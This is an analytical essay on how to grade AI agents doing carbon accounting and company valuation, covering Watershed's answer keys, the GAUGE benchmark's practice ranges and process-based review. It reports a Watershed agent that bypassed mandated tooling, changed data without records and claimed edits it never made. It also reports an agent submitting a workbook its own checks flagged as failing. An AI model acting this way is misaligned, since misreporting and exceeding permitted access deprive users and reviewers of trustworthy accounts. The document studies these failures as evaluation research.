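Watershed's work with Amazon's set is an especially revealing test of answer keys in carbon accounting because the company both used the key and examined its answers. Besides the key lime matched to quicklime, its climate scientists found "turkey chili" matched to the vegetable chilli, and "evaporated milk" matched to a process for evaporating milk that doesn't include the milk. Anyone who reads the database entries would agree that these three are mistakes, but basmati was a reasonable answer for unspecified rice, though not the only one.

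After correcting and expanding the labels, Watershed reported "defensible" matches on 98.9% of 275 Parakeet items, which means the system missed three. It counted six vaguer items separately. Watershed identified four faulty labels in its post, so at this level of accuracy, corrections to the answer key matter as much to the score as the system's remaining errors.

The 1,039 items on which the system scored 90.7% include the Parakeet items, foreign-language records, vague names and other awkward cases. By January 2026 the company had expanded the set to 1,198. The system gave an accepted answer for 91.2% of the clearly described items but only 59.7% of the vague ones, such as "plastic part". It scored 80% overall on 704 items drawn from customers' records and samples meant to represent them. A prospective customer would do better to plan around 80% than 98.9%.

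The vendor's own experts decided which answers were defensible after seeing outputs from the system they were grading. Watershed's post says that performance "improved even more" once they had updated the labels, but not by how much, or whether the person revising a label could see the system's answer to that item. After the beef and tofu errors, the team rewrote the system's instructions and tested it again on the same set, so Parakeet was no longer unseen data. Ulissi and colleagues acknowledge some risk that the system is overfitted, meaning that it does better on familiar test material than it would elsewhere. They add that the experts who wrote the labels followed the same matching criteria that are in the system's instructions. A high score therefore partly measures agreement with Watershed's own method.

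The corrections that Watershed describes look right, and there is no sign of bad faith. But reviewing an answer key after scoring tends to raise scores. Suppose a system matches the key on 90 of 100 items. Reviewers recheck the ten mismatches and decide that six were defensible, which raises the score to 96. If nobody rechecks the other 90, where the system and the key may have made the same mistake, the score can rise but not fall. Even reviewers who check every label may be swayed, because an answer looks more reasonable once somebody has proposed it and given a reason. The comparison with rival systems is also unfair if reviewers don't recheck those systems' unusual answers in the same way.

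Blind grading would deal with much of this. Watershed could give the same items to several outside practitioners, mix their answers with the system's, and remove the explanations and anything else that identifies the source. A second group would then mark each answer as defensible or not. The system's score might well fall, though probably not far on plain food items. The practitioners would also get a score, which Watershed's results don't include. The system's 90.7% on the harder set would be impressive if the practitioners scored 85%, but a reason for caution if they scored 97%.

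Blind grading doesn't settle which answers graders should accept. Watershed's system always proposes a match, so it matches ibuprofen to the general entry "chemical, organic", and Watershed says most experts would do the same. Amazon requires a factor to match the product exactly, so under its rule the right answer would presumably be "no match". Both policies make sense, because an accountant filling in a company-wide total needs a figure for every purchase, whereas someone comparing two painkillers would be better off knowing that the database has nothing suitable.

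### How a system can outscore the experts

An earlier version of *Online Resource 1*, Watershed's supplement by Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues, stated that human experts "generally perform worse than our auto-mapper". The April 2026 version omits this claim. It may be true, but an answer key with one answer per question can give experts lower scores than the system even when the system's judgement is no better than theirs.

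Suppose that a question has two defensible answers, such as splitting the winery's emissions by mass or by value, and that 60% of experts choose the first and 40% the second. Two experts drawn at random agree if both choose the first or both choose the second:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If one expert's answer serves as the key, another expert will match it 52% of the time. A system that always gives the majority answer will match it 60% of the time, so it will outscore the experts even if it follows a fixed rule without looking at the case.

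More generally, if a share p of experts prefers the majority answer, the system's advantage is:

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

| Split among experts | Two experts agree | Majority-answer system matches an expert | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 90% | 8 points |
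| 100 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Having several experts vote on the key makes it more stable but doesn't remove the effect. With three independent experts voting on the 60–40 question, the answer most experts favor wins about 65% of the time, so the system scores 65% and a fourth expert 53%. With a very large panel, that answer nearly always wins, and the system's score approaches 100% while the average expert's stays close to 60%. The 40% of experts who chose the other method are marked wrong even though they made no mistake.

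Training or tuning a system against such a key will also push it towards what most experts do. An agent that split its answers 60 to 40, as the profession does, would score only 52% against a single expert's key.

### Listing several accepted answers

Defenders of keys can reasonably reply that a key can keep a single reference answer for questions that have one, such as unit conversions, database lookups and figures on an invoice, and list several accepted answers for the rest. On the 60–40 question, an agent or an expert who chose either method would then get full marks, and the system's eight-point advantage would disappear.

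Watershed already accepts more than one answer for about 35% of the items in its expanded set. Of all items, 24.8% have two accepted answers, 7.3% have three and 3.1% have four or more. The company also keeps a list of banned answers, such as matching silicon to silicone, and deducts extra points when a system gives one. This seems a sensible way to distinguish an unusual choice from a blunder.

Scoring against one expert's answers instead of all accepted answers can change a ranking. Suppose that 65% of the items in a test have one answer, which experts and systems always get right. On the other 35%, experts split 60 to 40 between two accepted answers. A system that always follows the majority would score 86% against one expert's answers, and another expert would score 83%. Both would score 100% if the key included both accepted answers.

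Someone still has to decide which answers belong on the list. Balaji and colleagues suggest surveying researchers and practitioners to find the boundary of "acceptable ambiguities". Having outside practitioners draw up the list before anyone runs the system would also answer the main objection to Watershed's figures. They would inevitably miss some defensible answers, so the test would need an appeals process, preferably with reviewers who don't know whether a person or a machine gave the answer.

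Because a key usually scores each item separately, it still wouldn't catch an agent that switched allocation methods to make each product look better. An agent can also reach an accepted answer by a faulty method. Trellis' *Why AI carbon footprinting tools are prone to misleading results* describes a Watershed study in which leading models produced accurate footprints but couldn't reproduce the steps behind them.

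Lists also work better for categories than for quantities. The database has a limited number of entries for rice, so an expert can mark the acceptable ones. A discount rate could be 7%, 7.5% or 8.1%, and nobody can list every defensible value. The natural extension is to accept any value within a range, which is the idea behind GAUGE, a benchmark that bases its standard on the spread of professional practice.

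## The view that answers should be graded against the range of professional practice

A practice range is the span of values that professionals use for a quantity, such as a discount rate. An agent's figure passes if it falls inside the range, whether or not it matches any particular expert's. Auditors regularly make a similar judgement when they decide whether a company's estimate is acceptable without knowing the true amount.

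### The auditor's range

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued ISA 540 (Revised), the international standard on auditing estimates, in October 2018. Australia's standard setter, the AUASB, publishes its own version as ASA 540. To check an estimate, an auditor can look at what happened after the year end, test how management arrived at its figure, or develop an independent figure or range to compare with management's.

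To build a range, the auditor might run a different model, put other assumptions into the company's model, or look at comparable transactions. The range may include only amounts that are reasonable under the accounting rules and supported by sufficient evidence. According to AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the auditor doesn't need separate evidence for each amount. Showing that both ends are reasonable is normally enough to support the amounts in between.

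Suppose a company sets aside 3.7 million euros for warranty repairs, and the auditor's evidence supports anything from 4.0 to 4.6 million. The misstatement is 0.3 million, the distance from the company's figure to the nearest end of the range. If the company had set aside 4.1 million, there would be no misstatement, even if the auditor would have chosen 4.4 million.

A range is useful only if it excludes some answers. The previous standard required auditors to narrow the range until every outcome in it was reasonable, but it didn't define "reasonable". IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2018) records the board's concern that this could leave the range too wide, so the board replaced the instruction with the evidence test. Ranges can still be several times the materiality level for the accounts as a whole, particularly at banks and insurers. Under the AUASB guidance, a very wide range is a reason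 to recheck whether the evidence is good enough.

Auditors also have to look at the estimates together. A company's provisions, asset lives and discount rates might each be reasonable, yet all sit at the end of the range that gives the highest profit. The guidance says this pattern may indicate bias, so keeping every estimate within its range does not rule out bias.

### Analysts marked against each other

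GAUGE, published in July 2026, applies a similar idea to company valuations. Unlike the auditor's method, it takes its ranges from what professionals did, often for other companies, rather than from evidence about the company in question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, built it from 1,001 spreadsheets valuing 922 companies, which practising analysts had made for commercial work. Some of the team work for StepFun, a Chinese AI company whose model came seventeenth of the 24 they tested.

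To value a company, an analyst typically forecasts its cash flows, discounts them to today's value, subtracts net debt and divides by the number of shares. The discount rate is usually the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), which blends the return that shareholders expect with the after-tax cost of borrowing:

WACC = equity share × cost of equity + debt share × after-tax cost of debt

In one valuation of the manufacturer Emerson Electric, an agent put equity at 85.4% of the company's funding and its cost at 9.75%. Debt made up the other 14.6% and cost 3.6% after tax, so the WACC came to 8.85%. The cost of equity is the hardest of these figures to estimate. Analysts commonly start from a risk-free rate, such as the yield on government bonds, and add the equity risk premium (the extra return investors want for holding shares) multiplied by the company's beta, which measures how strongly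 its shares move with the market.

Before testing any agents, Lu and colleagues graded the analysts against one another. They had two or three independent spreadsheets for each of 65 companies, and used each spreadsheet in turn as the answer key for the others. They compared up to nine figures, and the score was the fraction that matched. A WACC matched if it was within half a percentage point, a revenue forecast if within 5%, and a share price if within 10%.

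The median score was 0.33 across the 108 comparisons that had at least three figures to compare. More than nine in ten scored below 0.70, and a third still did even after the researchers made every tolerance four times as wide.

| Figure | Analysts who matched | With tolerances three times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
| Equity risk premium | 42% | 81% |
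| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Beta | 27% | 67% |
| Long-term growth rate | 27% | 47% |
| Share price | 24% | 53% |
| WACC | 13% | 56% |

Agreement is highest on the risk-free rate, which anyone can look up, and lowest on the WACC, which combines several contestable inputs. Two analysts' WACCs for the same company typically differed by 1.47 percentage points, enough to change a valuation substantially. In an invented example, a business will pay out 100 million euros next year, and the amount will grow by 2.5% a year forever. At a WACC of 8%, the business is worth 100 / (0.08 − 0.025), or 1,818 million euros. At 9.47%, it is worth 1,435 million, 21% less.

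The audit shows convincingly that one analyst's spreadsheet makes a poor answer key for another's, but the reasons are less clear because the spreadsheets differ in date, purpose and quality as well as in judgement. Dates don't seem to explain much, since the median was still 0.33 among spreadsheets built from the same year's accounts, and none of the 14 comparisons of share prices in that group agreed within 10%. However, a third of the comparisons failed on the risk-free rate, which requires little professional judgement beyond choosing a bond, so some of the analysts may have been out of date or wrong. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted each pair of spreadsheets in both directions. The WACC figures come from 61 pairs and the share prices from only 17.

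### Code checks and caps

GAUGE has 196 tasks. In each, the agent gets three years of a company's accounts, any published management guidance, and a cut-off date, but not other analysts' forecasts. It has 30 minutes, without internet access, to produce an eleven-sheet workbook with five years of forecasts, a short investment memo, and a file listing every key assumption with its source.

Lu and colleagues score this work on 56 criteria. Ordinary code checks 29 of them, such as whether the historical figures match the accounts. An AI judge scores 23 that require reading, such as whether the revenue forecast is based on real drivers like price and volume. Numerical rules decide the other four. On each criterion, the work earns 0 points for a fail, 60 for a pass or 100 for excellence, although the code checks have no "excellent" grade. The researchers average the points within groups of related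 criteria, then across the groups in each of five areas, and then across the areas.

An average can hide a fatal flaw, so eight structural failures cap the total score. A workbook can score no more than 40 if its balance sheet doesn't balance, 50 if too many forecasts are typed-in numbers instead of formulas, and 35 if a forecast depends on information from after the cut-off date.

DeepSeek v4-flash's valuation of the telecoms company Verizon shows why a cap makes sense. It passed 24 of the 25 applicable criteria, failing only on the balance sheet, which was out by more than 21% of total assets in every forecast year. The workbook's checks sheet showed "FAIL" five times, but the agent submitted it anyway. Its memo valued the shares at about $35 to $42, while the workbook gave $108.57. The cap cut the score from 69.6 to 40. When the researchers removed the caps and simply added up the credit,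 11 of the 276 pairwise rankings of models reversed, and in ten of those the model with more structural failures moved ahead.

The caps have a weakness too, because professionally built models from brokers also triggered them. Working analysts type in some assumptions by hand, combine several statements on one sheet and leave broken links to data terminals. Lu and colleagues kept the caps and instead checked them against models in the required format. That is reasonable for a test with written instructions, but a capped score can reflect a layout problem in an otherwise sound valuation.

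### How the range rule works

For the WACC, the range depends on the industry and on one reference analyst, the author of the professional spreadsheet for that company. The researchers take the industry's values from the 10th to the 90th percentile. They then keep only the part within 3.74 percentage points of the reference analyst's figure, because nine in ten pairs of analysts differed by no more than that:

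lower limit = the higher of (industry 10th percentile) and (reference WACC − 3.74)

upper limit = the lower of (industry 90th percentile) and (reference WACC + 3.74)

An answer within these limits earns full credit, and one that misses them by no more than half the width of the range earns partial credit.

Suppose the middle 80% of WACCs in an industry run from 7% to 11%, and the reference analyst used 8.5%. The range within 3.74 points of 8.5% is 4.76% to 12.24%, which contains the industry range, so the limits stay at 7% and 11%. The range between those limits is 4 points wide, and partial credit extends 2 points beyond each end.

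| Agent's WACC | Position | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Inside 7% to 11% | 100 |
| 12% | Outside, but within 5% to 13% | 60 |
| 14% | Outside both | 0 |

Only one other rule uses a range. It checks whether the valuation implies sensible price-to-earnings ratios, and accepts any within 20% of the reference analyst's. A third rule gives credit when the profit margins of a company's divisions differ by at least 3 percentage points. The last rule compares the forecast profit margin with the reference analyst's forecast, and gives full credit only within 1.5 percentage points or 8%. Using a single reference answer with a tolerance is odd given the paper's title.

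The range rules also carry little weight. When every criterion applies, the WACC rule accounts for 2.5 points out of 100. The ranking of the agents barely changes when all four numerical rules are left out (a rank correlation of 0.965 with the full ranking), but it changes considerably when the AI judge's criteria are left out (0.683). GAUGE is good evidence that professionals disagree, but its ranking of agents therefore provides fairly little evidence about how well practice ranges work as a grading method. The ranking depends much more on the judge, which matched a panel of experts on 86.7% of the cases they checked.

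### Testing the ranges themselves

A range that accepts every answer is useless, so Lu and colleagues ran two tests on the industry ranges. First, they recalculated each range without a given company and checked whether the real analysts' figures for that company fell inside it. About 82% of the WACCs did, which is reassuring but expected, since each range is designed to cover the middle 80% of the industry.

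Then they shifted the same figures up and down and tested them again. Moving a WACC by 1.47 points, the typical gap between two analysts, took it out of the range only 29% of the time. A shift of 2.94 points did so 58% of the time, and a shift of 4.41 points 80%. The range therefore catches most very large errors but misses many smaller ones that are still serious. An error of nearly 3 points in a company's WACC could lower its valuation by a third or raise it by half, and more than two in five such errors would still pass. The scoring rule is somewhat stricter than this test because it also uses the reference analyst's figure.

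Narrower limits catch more errors but also reject more genuine figures. Across six assumptions, including the WACC, the published limits accept 81% of genuine figures and reject 66% of those shifted by twice the typical gap. The narrowest limits the researchers tried reject 90% of the shifted figures, but also 44% of the genuine ones.

An expert who draws up a range alone will probably make it too narrow. Many of the spreadsheets contain something close to such a range, because the analyst valued the company by several methods or showed how the price changes with the assumptions. In 39 comparisons, the span of an analyst's own results contained the other analyst's share price only 54% of the time.

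### People and agents on the same tasks

Lu and colleagues also gave GAUGE to 55 people: 12 senior analysts, 18 junior analysts and 25 finance students. Each person did three tasks with the same materials and instructions as the agents. They had no internet access and, unlike the agents, no time limit. They typically took three and a half to four and a half hours per task. An attempt that produced no valid workbook scored zero.

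The researchers then tested 24 agents on 48 tasks each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 53.4, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 49.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol with 46.5.

| | Overall score | Construction criteria passed | Judgement criteria passed | Attempts that triggered a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 17% |
| Junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% | 55% |
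| Students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.4 | 93% | 78% | 10% |

People with more experience scored higher. The weakest senior scored 83.8 and the strongest junior 76.6, and the order of the three groups didn't depend on who got which tasks. A benchmark that measured only how neat the spreadsheets were would be unlikely to separate the groups so cleanly.

The comparison between people and agents is much less reliable, because the overall scores don't fit the published scoring rule. Code checks can earn at most 60 points each, so a flawless workbook would score about 79 if every criterion applied. Dropping the criteria that don't apply to a company could raise that to at most about 84. But the seniors averaged 88.3, even though 17% of their attempts triggered a cap of 60 or lower. The juniors also outscored Claude Fable 5 while passing fewer criteria of both kinds and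 triggering caps more than five times as often. The researchers may have scored the people with a different version of the rule, or the table may contain an error.

Until they clear this up, the 35-point gap between the seniors and the best agent deserves little weight. The pass rates, if right, show a smaller gap. Claude Fable 5 matched the seniors on construction, trailed them by 11 points on judgement, and beat the juniors on both.

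The gap between construction and judgement doesn't depend on the human scores. All 24 agents passed a larger share of the construction criteria than of the judgement criteria, and the median gap was 26 points. In 98% of applicable cases, the agents correctly defined free cash flow, which is a textbook formula. Only 2% separated spending that keeps a business running from spending that expands it, and only 9% tested how the valuation would respond to a change in the business itself, such as in sales volumes. In the Emerson valuation, Claude Fable 5 varied only the WACC and the long-term growth rate and got no credit. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the task prompt gave that pair as an example, so this zero seems harsh.

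The test conditions probably lowered the agents' scores. The researchers switched off extended thinking, where a model reasons at length before answering, wherever the provider allowed it. They couldn't switch it off for Claude Fable 5, which may have helped that model rank first. Each agent also had only one scored attempt at each task. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July, so these results describe the agents of mid-2026.

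### The same answer for every company

An agent can satisfy the WACC rule without looking at the company. In the invented industry, where the range runs from 7% to 11%, an agent that always answers 9% would get full credit for every company whose reference analyst chose a figure between 5.26% and 12.74%, which is likely to be nearly all of them.

Suppose two companies in that industry are each expected to pay out 100 million euros next year, growing by 2.5% a year. One has long contracts and steady customers, and its analyst uses a WACC of 7.5%. The other depends on a single product, and its analyst uses 10.5%. At these rates, the companies are worth 2,000 million and 1,250 million euros. An agent that uses 9% for both values each at 1,538 million, which undervalues the safe company by 23% and overvalues the risky one by 23%. It still earns full marks on the WACC for both. An agent that swapped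 the rates, using 10.5% for the safe company and 7.5% for the risky one, would also earn full marks.

The rule can even favour the constant answer over careful work. Suppose a third company is so unusual that its analyst settles on 13%. The limits are now 9.26% and 11%, with partial credit from 8.39% to 11.87%. The agent that always answers 9% gets 60 points, while the analyst who studied the company gets nothing.

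Shifting the analysts' figures doesn't test for this problem, because the industry median always falls within the industry range. A more direct check would be to run a trivial program that always answers with the median and publish its score next to the agents' scores.

The agents that Lu and colleagues tested tended to give riskier companies higher rates. Their rankings of companies correlated with the reference analysts' rankings at 0.36 to 0.42, about the same as two analysts' rankings do with each other (0.38). But of 532 WACCs the agents produced, 40% were round numbers (exact multiples of half a percentage point), compared with 12% of the analysts'. The researchers also found that showing an agent a table of typical industry values raised its score for valuation judgement by 4 points.

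GAUGE has several defences against an agent that just aims for the middle of the range. The reference analyst's figure narrows that range, the WACC rule is worth only 2.5 points, and the AI judge separately checks whether the WACC fits the company's mix of debt and equity. Every key assumption needs a source that a checker can find. The researchers have also held back about 600 spreadsheets for future versions, so developers can't tune a system to all of them.

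These measures limit how much an agent can gain overall by giving a constant answer, but they don't make the WACC rule itself better at detecting one. The correlation between the agent's ordering of companies and the analysts' would reveal it immediately, because an agent that gives every company the same rate produces no ordering. Lu and colleagues calculate this correlation but leave it out of the score. Including it would take little extra work, and it would follow auditors' practice of reviewing estimates together as well as individually.

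### When common practice is wrong

A range based on professional practice also includes any mistake that most of the profession makes. Lu and colleagues concede that showing professionals use a value "is weaker than being correct". Some early studies of corn ethanol, for example, assigned none of the refinery's emissions to its co-products. If a benchmark had taken its range from those studies, the answer of an agent that handled the co-products properly might have fallen outside it.

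Ranges can also go out of date. If interest rates rise by 2 points after most of the spreadsheets were made, the industry's range should move up by roughly the same amount, from 7–11% to about 9–13%, but the benchmark will still have the old one. An agent that correctly answers 11.5% will then lose marks, while one that repeats last year's 8% will get full credit.

Shared habits are harder to spot in GAUGE's data because the spreadsheets, the seniority labels and the 55 participants all came through one commercial provider's network, and the companies are disproportionately American. Senior analysts might do well partly because they follow the same conventions as the people whose work set the standard.

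Under ISA 540, auditors decide whether an amount belongs in the range by the evidence for it, regardless of how common it is. A benchmark has no such test, but it could come closer by sending answers outside the range to experts instead of failing them automatically. The experts would review the agent's evidence and widen the range if it held up. This would take more work than applying a formula, but only the outlying answers would need it.

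### Ranges for carbon footprints

GAUGE's approach needs a large collection of professional work on comparable cases, including some that several people assessed independently. Such collections rarely exist for footprints. The six practitioners in the wine study would provide only a very rough range, and the published estimates for ethanol vary so much that a test based on them would accept almost any answer. An auditor who arrived at a range that wide would look for better evidence, which here means separating the studies by crop, region and system boundary before calculating a range.

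Ranges suit quantities that nobody can observe, such as a site's electricity use in a month with no meter reading. If 35,000 and 42,000 kWh are both reasonable, then 38,000 probably is too. But ranges don't suit a choice between permitted methods. In the invented winery, the four methods gave footprints between 1.00 and 1.25 kg. A footprint of 1.07 kg is inside that range, but none of the methods produces it. It might come from a defensible fifth method or from a misread invoice, and a grader who sees only the number can't tell which.

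## The view that steps and reasons should be graded, not only the answer

A grader who could see how the agent arrived at 1.07 kg would know whether it had used an unusual method or misread an invoice. Supporters of grading the steps think this matters most where experts disagree. They argue that if four footprints for one wine are defensible, matching one of them proves little, so graders should instead check whether the method was sound, whether someone else can trace it, and whether the system would do the same thing again.

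Auditors already work under a rule like this. Under ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, an audit team's file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the team's work, the evidence it gathered, and the significant judgements behind its conclusions. Because an experienced auditor would know the auditing standards and the company's industry, the file can leave out the basics.

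The company set aside 3.7 million euros for warranty repairs, but the auditor's range started at 4.0 million. A file that recorded only a misstatement of 0.3 million would fail the ISA 230 test. A better file would include the repair data, the auditor's reason for expecting costs to rise, and management's argument that they wouldn't. Another auditor reading that file might have started the range at 3.9 million, which is fine because she can see where she differs from the first auditor and why.

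Under ISA 230, auditors may use a spoken explanation to clarify the audit file, but not to replace it. They must also record how they dealt with evidence that contradicted a significant conclusion, though they needn't write down every small judgement. The standard covers the auditor's own papers and not the company's calculations, so it applies only by analogy to an agent that builds footprints, but the analogy is useful. If someone asks an agent afterwards why it chose an emission factor, the model composes an answer on the spot, and that answer is equivalent to a spoken explanation.

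### How Watershed restricts its agent

In his AI Engineer talk, Andrew Dumit argues for grading steps and reasons in carbon accounting. He says that a right answer can be reached in many wrong ways, and that experts will dispute many right answers, as the six assessments of one wine illustrate. Mathematicians have a similar problem when a model gives the correct final answer with a faulty proof, but they can at least verify the answer. Dumit concludes that the process is the main thing left to check.

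His example is an agent that edits models of supply chains. Watershed stores each product as a graph, a network whose nodes are materials or processing steps. The graph for a pair of jeans links denim, thread, labels and a zip to the energy, transport and packaging they need, and can have thousands of nodes. A user might want the agent to make the same change to a hundred products.

The first version of the agent explored the graphs with specialised tools. It could handle one graph, but given several, it might treat the first two differently and forget the third. Watershed then switched to an agent that writes its own programs, which could loop through every graph and handle requests that nobody had planned for. This caused new problems. The agent was told to write in one programming language but used another that it found on its machine. It changed the underlying data directly, leaving no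 record of where the new values came from. Sometimes it reported edits that it hadn't made. Most of Watershed's users aren't programmers, so they couldn't find these problems by reading the code.

Watershed's solution was to let the agent write any code but require every edit to a graph to go through a software kit with a fixed set of operations, such as finding a node by its exact name or setting a rate. The kit separates values that a user may edit from values that the system calculates. For example, if a pair of jeans contains 0.6 kg of denim at 20 kg CO2e per kilogram, the system calculates 12 kg CO2e for the denim, and the agent can't overwrite that figure. To lower it, the agent has to change the weight or the factor, and a reviewer can then ask why.

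Watershed's system also decides whether the agent has finished. When the agent appears ready, the system checks the code for faults, looks for conflicting edits, runs the code itself and validates the output. Any failure goes back to the agent. If everything passes, the system produces a report of the changes that a user can read without seeing the code.

In one such report, two kinds of edit across 50 graphs produced 749 changes and cut the modelled emissions by 45.6%. No factory had changed anything, so a reviewer would want to know where the reduction came from. The report shows that one of the two edits accounts for most of it, and the reviewer can open each graph to see which nodes changed. But the report doesn't show whether the assumption behind that edit was reasonable. AI Engineer's write-up similarly notes that an agent can follow a valid process and leave a clear record but still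 make a judgement the user didn't intend.

Dumit also reports that success on Watershed's internal editing tests rose from about 43% to 92%. He credits better instructions, worked examples, clearer tools, and having the agent plan before it acts. He doesn't say how many tasks the tests included or how the company scored them, so the figure is weak evidence. The list of failures is more persuasive, since a vendor has little reason to invent failures. Checking only the final total would have missed most of them.

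### Criteria for three uses

In their 2025 criteria, which depend on what an AI system does, Ulissi and colleagues try to turn this approach into something an outside reviewer could apply. They consulted two verification firms and more than a dozen practitioners who work on carbon accounting at large companies, then tested draft criteria on Watershed's own systems. They found that comparing finished footprints with published ones wasn't enough, because a system can get a correct result for the wrong reasons.

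| Use | What the system does | What reviewers should check |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Matches each purchase to an existing database entry | Twelve criteria, including accuracy against expert matches, repeatability and an audit trail |
| Modelling | Builds a product's supply chain, estimating missing materials, energy and transport | The same twelve for its matches, plus nine more, including major assumptions and uncertainty |
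| Standards-compliant use | Produces a footprint that meets a named standard | No common list, because each standard has its own requirements |

For the winery, a mapping system would look up a factor for red wine, while a modelling system would model the grapes, fuel and bottle. Only a system that claims to comply with ISO 14044 would have to show that it followed the standard's order of preference for handling the grape residue. Packaging alone has six methods, and Ulissi and colleagues expect that a person would usually have to tell the system which requirements apply.

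Repeatability is the easiest criterion to put a number on. The tester gives the system the same item several times and calculates:

repeatability = runs that gave the most common answer / all runs

Imagine that an agent matches "aluminium bracket" ten times. It chooses primary aluminium seven times, recycled aluminium twice and an aluminium alloy once, so its repeatability is 7/10, or 0.7. Ulissi and colleagues also suggest normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread out. If p is the share of runs that gave each answer:

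normalised entropy = −Σ p log₂(p) / log₂(number of different answers)

For the bracket, this is 1.157 / 1.585, or about 0.73. A value near 0 means that nearly all runs agree, and 1 means that they split evenly. An even split scores 1 whether there are two answers or ten, so the tester also needs the number of different answers, which is three here. If all ten runs agree, the formula divides zero by zero, so the tester has to enter 0 by hand.

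None of these measures reflects how much the agent's choice affects emissions. If primary aluminium has a factor of 10 kg CO2e per kilogram and recycled aluminium a factor of 1, an agent that switches between them changes the bracket's footprint tenfold from one run to another. An agent that switched in the same proportions between three nearly identical grades of steel would get the same score, although the total would barely change. A useful test would also report the spread in kilograms of CO2e. The measures don't check accuracy either, so a system that always chooses the same wrong entry scores a perfect 1.

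Ulissi and colleagues set no pass mark, but they say a system should be at least as consistent as human experts. To apply this standard, an evaluator would have to give the experts the same items twice.

### Reviewing the system instead of each footprint

Ulissi and colleagues propose that reviewers approve the system instead of checking every line. Once a reviewer has confirmed that the software converts units correctly, there is no point in checking each conversion. They warn that companies could otherwise spend millions of dollars on repetitive reviews, money better spent on reducing emissions.

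Checking a sample makes good sense for conversions and lookups. It is riskier for judgements, because a sample can miss many errors. A reviewer who checks 60 random matches out of 10,000 and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, but nearly 500 matches could still be wrong. If they all involve one type of plastic that a product uses heavily, that product's footprint could be badly wrong.

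The criteria also accept an audit trail "at the bulk level" or on example data, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. A reviewer might learn how the system usually handles aluminium but not why it chose primary aluminium for this bracket. That is acceptable for a part that makes up a tiny fraction of the total, and ISA 230 makes a similar allowance for minor matters. But if aluminium accounts for a third of the company's footprint, a bulk record falls well short of what an auditor would need. Ulissi and colleagues say reviewers should still examine the most important results, and requiring an individual record for each of those would be a small step.

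An approval is also valid only for the version the reviewer tested. The criteria call for version tracking and new performance tests after every major update. Watershed sells the kind of system the criteria cover, so it has an interest in cheaper reviews. Its argument about cost would still apply to any vendor.

### Tests that need no answer key

Some checks on an agent's work don't depend on knowing the right answer. A property test checks for a feature that every acceptable answer must have, whatever the figure.

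Watershed began using these tests after answer keys proved too hard to maintain. In *Build evals you can sustain*, Parikh and Dumit describe how the company built a tool that drafts sustainability reports from a customer's documents. The team first tried to list the points each draft should contain. Experts spent hours labelling examples that went out of date within weeks, because customers kept supplying new types of document. The team then asked which failure would hurt customers most, and decided it was publishing a claim the model had made up. So they tested whether the sources supported every claim in a draft. Engineers could build that test without the experts, and it kept working when the documents changed.

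Similar tests would suit other parts of the work:

- The shares in an allocation add up to 100%.
- Doubling the quantity of every purchase doubles the emissions calculated from them.
- Changing the order of the purchase records leaves the total the same.
- Every product uses the same allocation method unless the record gives a reason for the difference.

The last of these would catch an accountant or agent that switches methods to flatter the wine, which scoring each figure separately misses.

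Property tests can reject bad work, but a draft that passes them may still be poor. A draft report could have a source for every claim and still omit a chemical spill or contain only one trivial sentence. Deciding whether a source supports a claim may also take judgement. If a supplier writes that its factory "aims to use" renewable power, a careless checker might accept this as support for a claim that the factory does use it.

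### Blocking comparisons between unlike figures

Wang and Shen (2026), in *Do Not Compare Apples and Offsets*, built a tool to prevent this kind of slippage. Their ESG Alignment Skill is a set of instructions and rules applied to a company's disclosures before a user draws a conclusion from them. A language model first fills in a record for each disclosure, with fixed fields for the quantity, its unit, the year, the part of the company it covers, and the exact quotation it came from. The model leaves a field empty if the text doesn't give a value.

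The tool then applies rules to check whether the records can be compared. In Wang and Shen's example, Toyota reports that 42% of its electricity in 2023 was renewable, and Apple reports 38%. The tool can rank those two as long as the figures cover comparable parts of each business. BP offers only a commitment to be carbon neutral by 2050, so the tool excludes it rather than ranking all three. A separate check sorts claims into reported actions, aspirations and statements too vague to classify.

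The researchers compared the tool, which uses the older OpenAI model GPT-4o to fill in its records, with GPT-4o answering directly. On 200 comparisons, the tool made the right decision 180 times and GPT-4o alone 174 times. Neither allowed an invalid comparison. The tool did slightly better because it refused fewer valid ones, 20% against 26%, so this test gives no evidence that it blocks invalid comparisons better than GPT-4o alone. The tool was also better at classifying vague claims. GPT-4o alone misclassified 15.7% of them as reported actions, while the tool made no mistakes on 200 claims of all kinds. Wang and Shen acknowledge that they designed both sets of cases around the failures the tool is meant to prevent.

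They also tried 30 deliberately awkward comparisons with a different model, Kimi K2.6. The tool got 22 right. It allowed three of the 21 invalid comparisons, including one between global and European figures, and refused five of the nine valid ones. In one case it failed to recognise that 2.5 million tonnes and 2,500 kilotonnes are the same amount.

That is a poor result, but Wang and Shen could use the records to trace some failures to missing or mistaken rules, such as the lack of any check on geography, and others to the model's misreading of units and abbreviations. An engineer can fix each of these. If the model had only answered yes or no, they would have had eight wrong answers and little indication of what to fix.

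### When the total is better than the steps

Carbon footprints are a harder test of this view. *PCFBench* (2026), a benchmark from Krishna Rao and colleagues at Watershed, divides footprint calculation into tasks that a grader can score separately. It has 614 expert-labeled items across six tasks, which include breaking a product down into components, matching materials to database entries, extracting quantities of materials and energy from technical documents, and estimating the total. The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, according to Trellis.

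When asked directly for the total, the strongest models came within a factor of two of the declared figure for 77% of products. This standard is generous, since any answer from 5 to 20 kg passes if the declared footprint is 10 kg. The results of all four methods for the invented wine would also pass. When the models built the footprint step by step, the rate fell to between 37% and 58%.

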